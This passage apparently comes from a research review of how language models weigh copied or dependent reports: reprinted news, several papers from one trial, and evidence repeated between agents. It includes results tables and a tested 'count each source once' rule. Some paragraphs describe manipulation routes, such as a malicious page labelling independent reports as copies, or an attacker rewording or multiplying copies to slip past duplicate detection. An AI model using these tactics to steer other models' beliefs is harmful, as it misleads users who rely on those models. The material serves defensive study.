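| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.914 | 0.124 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted the reports at every level of dependence. At complete dependence, it treated three copies almost as three separate reports, which would move the assistant's probability from 0.70 to 0.93 instead of 0.81. GPT-6 Luna mostly ignored the reports, and more than half of its answers repeated the prior.

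Averaging the four models' weights would have hidden these errors. At a dependence of 0.3, the mean weight was 1.679, close to the correct 1.702, because Haiku's overcounting and Luna's undercounting nearly cancelled out. The weights for Haiku and Luna are rough summaries, since their answers varied a good deal around the fitted pattern.

Opus and Sol also had an advantage because they ran with a low level of reasoning, while Haiku and Luna ran with none. Haiku could still write out some working before its answer. In a later run on 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues told the models to show no reasoning. Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of answers within 0.001 of the correct one fell from 375 to 75. Part of the difference between the models may therefore come from how much working they could do before answering.

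Another test replaced one report with either a word-for-word copy or a paraphrase of an earlier report, and labelled its origin. Opus and Sol treated copies and paraphrases alike and gave a new report the correct amount of extra weight, while Haiku gave a new report 1.2 to 2.8 times that amount.

### Telling a model to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. In this experiment, the instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source and treat it as right 65% of the time. Like any rule that counts each evidence root once, this loses evidence when later reports contain new information.

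Suppose an assistant at 0.70 reads six independent reports on the bridge claim, three from each of two websites. The first site's reports all affirm the claim. The second site's earliest report denies it, and its two later ones affirm it. Counting all six, the assistant has four more affirmations than denials and should answer 0.965. If it counts only each site's earliest report, the affirmation and denial cancel and it stays at 0.70, which gives an excess Brier score of 0.070. If it counts each site's majority verdict as one report, it answers 0.889, and the excess is 0.006.

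The next table gives each model's average excess Brier score without and with the instruction. Opus and Sol share a column because their scores were the same to three decimal places.

| Dependence | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.014 → 0.043 | 0.079 → 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.019 → 0.025 | 0.047 → 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.022 → 0.013 | 0.043 → 0.038 |
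| 1 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.031 → 0.001 | 0.029 → 0.026 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case. They had been almost perfectly accurate without it, so following it introduced the rule's error into their answers. At zero dependence, someone acting on the answer the models considered likelier would have been right about 7 percentage points less often than without the instruction.

Haiku's results changed from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.030 as dependence rose, although it followed the rule about equally often at the lowest and highest levels (727 and 729 of 744 cases). Over that range, the rule became more accurate and Haiku's unaided answers became less accurate.

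Luna improved at zero dependence, although it mostly did not follow the rule. It matched the rule's answer in 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the prior. In the 415 cases where the rule's answer differed from the prior, Luna gave that answer once. At the other levels of dependence, its improvements were too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

The gain without compliance is easier to understand from the arithmetic. If b is the correct probability, f the rule's answer and q the model's answer, then

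(q − b)² = (f − b)² + (q − f)² + 2(q − f)(f − b).

The terms on the right are the rule's own error, the model's departure from the rule, and a correction that is negative when the departure is toward the correct answer. For Luna at zero dependence, the first two terms average 0.044 and 0.034. Their sum is 0.078, but Luna's actual score was 0.065, so its departures from the rule tended to be toward the correct answer. Ranking the models by compliance alone would put Opus and Sol first and Luna last at this level, the reverse of ranking them by how much the instruction helped.

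Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which explained that copies add nothing and warned against both overcounting and undercounting. It never worsened a model's average score by more than 0.0002. But at complete dependence it improved the score of Haiku, the model that needed help, by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict rule. Grouping the reports under source headings changed the four models' average score by less than 0.002 at every level.

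The strict rule helped two open models even more when the reports were completely dependent. Qwen2.5-32B gave three copies the weight of 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma-3-27B gave them the weight of 5.5. The rule improved the models' scores by 0.078 and 0.043, respectively, even though their answers seldom matched the rule's.

### Copies of invented news

Web pages seldom come with a stated correlation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* examines a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, in which software matched 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many articles' counterparts. The researchers labelled 150 matched pairs and found that the most common reasons for a match were that both outlets carried the same agency story (52 pairs) or had the same owner (40). Another 27 were false matches caused by shared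 text such as login notices.

The researchers then asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The models could not have learned about these people in training, and they accepted almost none of the claims when given no report. The table shows the share they accepted after reading reports from invented outlets. The note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

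| What the model read | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies and the note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten copies and the note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |

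The change from one report to three copies is more informative than the overall acceptance rate. The models accepted true claims about invented people about as often as false ones, which is reasonable because they had no other information. But a copy should not change the estimate, and two extra copies turned most of Llama 3.2's and phi4's rejections into acceptances. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report.

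Because true/false answers can exaggerate this effect, the researchers repeated part of the test with an "Unsure" option. After one report, phi4 answered "True" for 33% of the claims and "Unsure" for the rest. After three copies of the report, it answered "True" for 96%.

Much of the effect depended on the outlets' names. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama 3.2 therefore responded to the variety of outlets rather than to repetition itself. Reports from different outlets are not necessarily independent, since many papers can print the same agency story.

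Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which accepted 93% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. The models may have treated long runs of identical text as suspicious. Kawada and Kellis similarly found that most models discount exact repetitions much more than their response to a single message would predict. This discount gives little protection if an attacker rewords the copies.

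Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most strongly to the note. Under Bayes' rule, if three reprints are one source, the model should accept the claims as often as it does after one report, which was 64% of the time. Instead it accepted none, not even the true ones, apparently because it took the note as a warning against the story. When it could answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim, which is more sensible.

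A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any model. When the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, while phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted nearly all the claims. A malicious page could exploit this sensitivity by describing independent reports as copies. Shao and colleagues cite a finding from *Copies or Sources?* (2026) that milder statements about sources can also reduce the effect of distinct documents, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds.

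### Several papers from one trial

In medical research, one clinical trial often leads to several papers with different titles, authors and results. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models treat such papers as separate confirmations. In one case, about erenumab, a drug for preventing migraine, the model first read the main report of a trial called STRIVE, and then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a different trial, ARISE.

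When asked directly which paper came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, it had to combine the evidence and record whether the added paper was independent corroboration. There, it wrongly recorded the later STRIVE analysis as independent in all five attempts, and it made the same mistake in two other cases, on asthma and kidney disease. However, it recognised literal repeats in all 45 attempts across nine cases.

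Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between identifying a source's track record and using it. Krishna and colleagues closed the gap for GPT-5.5 by showing it trial identifiers and telling it to combine papers from the same trial. In two further cases, this reduced the error from four of five attempts to none, and the model still counted the independent trial every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B continued to make the error in every attempt.

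These results come from a few selected cases, and repeating a case shows only how stable the model's answer is. The models also recorded corroboration only as yes or no, so it is impossible to calculate how overconfident they became. Grouping reports by trial is right as long as the model still uses any new evidence in a later paper, such as a longer follow-up of the same patients. The count-once rule made Opus and Sol ignore such evidence.

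### Evidence passed between agents

Teams of AI agents can create repetition when several agents restate a fact that all of them have read. Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, isolated the effect of this repetition on a single agent. They gave it one copy of every piece of evidence that only one agent had held, and repeated the evidence that all the agents shared. Eight copies of each shared sentence made both models answer correctly less often on both sets of tasks.

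| Task and model | Without the extra copies | Eight copies of shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B | 78% | 70% |
| HiddenBench, Olmo-3-7B | 67% | 44% |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-8B | 75% | 25% |
| Puzzles, Olmo-3-7B | 54% | 9% |

The agent had the same information in both columns. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether its errors came from double counting or from the extra text distracting it from the evidence that appeared only once.

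Agents also alter what they pass on. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent claims through chains of five agents that each summarised the previous agent's text. When the agents ran on five different small models, only 31% of the final versions still meant the same as the original. When all five agents ran on the same model, 63% kept the original meaning, and this rose to 97% when each agent also passed on a structured record of the claim's source, evidence and history. The record changed the task from free summary to filling in fields, which may explain part of the improvement.

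This drift makes copies harder to recognise. When an agent relays a claim and adds an invented name or figure, the claim looks more like a separate report.

### Dependence that a model has to infer

The best models' near-perfect results in the artificial world depended on having exact figures in the prompt. In a follow-up on 998 cases, Shao and colleagues withheld the correlation and the error rates of the readings and reports, and described the dependence only in words, using one of four levels. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had both matched the exact answer in all 998 cases when given the full figures. With the verbal description, Claude Opus 5.5 matched it in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. The answers that didn't match are not necessarily mistakes, because the exact answer used information that the models no longer had. Both models still adjusted their weights in the right direction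 as the described dependence rose.

Ordinary web pages don't include even a verbal description of how reports are related. A model that mistook three copied reports in the artificial world for independent ones would raise its probability from 0.70 to 0.937, when the correct answer is 0.813. The tests on ordinary text used older or smaller models than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so it is unclear how well the strongest models infer dependence. GPT-5.5's errors with medical papers suggest that a model can calculate well and still fail to infer dependence.

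*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* proposes training a model to use information about where reports came from. The model learns to keep its estimate unchanged when a message only relays earlier evidence, and to respond to new evidence by the same amount however many relays came before it. This addresses models' failure to use information about origins when they have it, but someone still has to supply that information.

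Software can supply some of that information by grouping copies before the model reads them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested this by inserting claims into 15,084 real articles and showing the model only one report from each detected group. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9%. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

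A standard text-matching method for detecting copied reports found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that three language models had reworded. A second test, added to catch such rewrites, measured what share of a report's names, dates, figures and quotations were missing from an earlier, similar report. A low share suggests a rewrite. This test caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% when phi4 added invented details.

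Human journalists' rewrites were much harder to detect. Reporters working from a press release usually add local names and figures, and the test identified only 17% of such articles as sharing a source.

Accepting a claim just because two apparently separate groups report it is also risky. If the software detects each copy with probability 0.92, the chance that at least one of ten copies goes undetected is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and an attacker can raise that chance by sending more copies. In a simulation, a rule that required two separate groups accepted 57% of copied lies and rejected half of the true claims. No method that looks for copying can detect two outlets that agree to publish the same falsehood in separately written articles.
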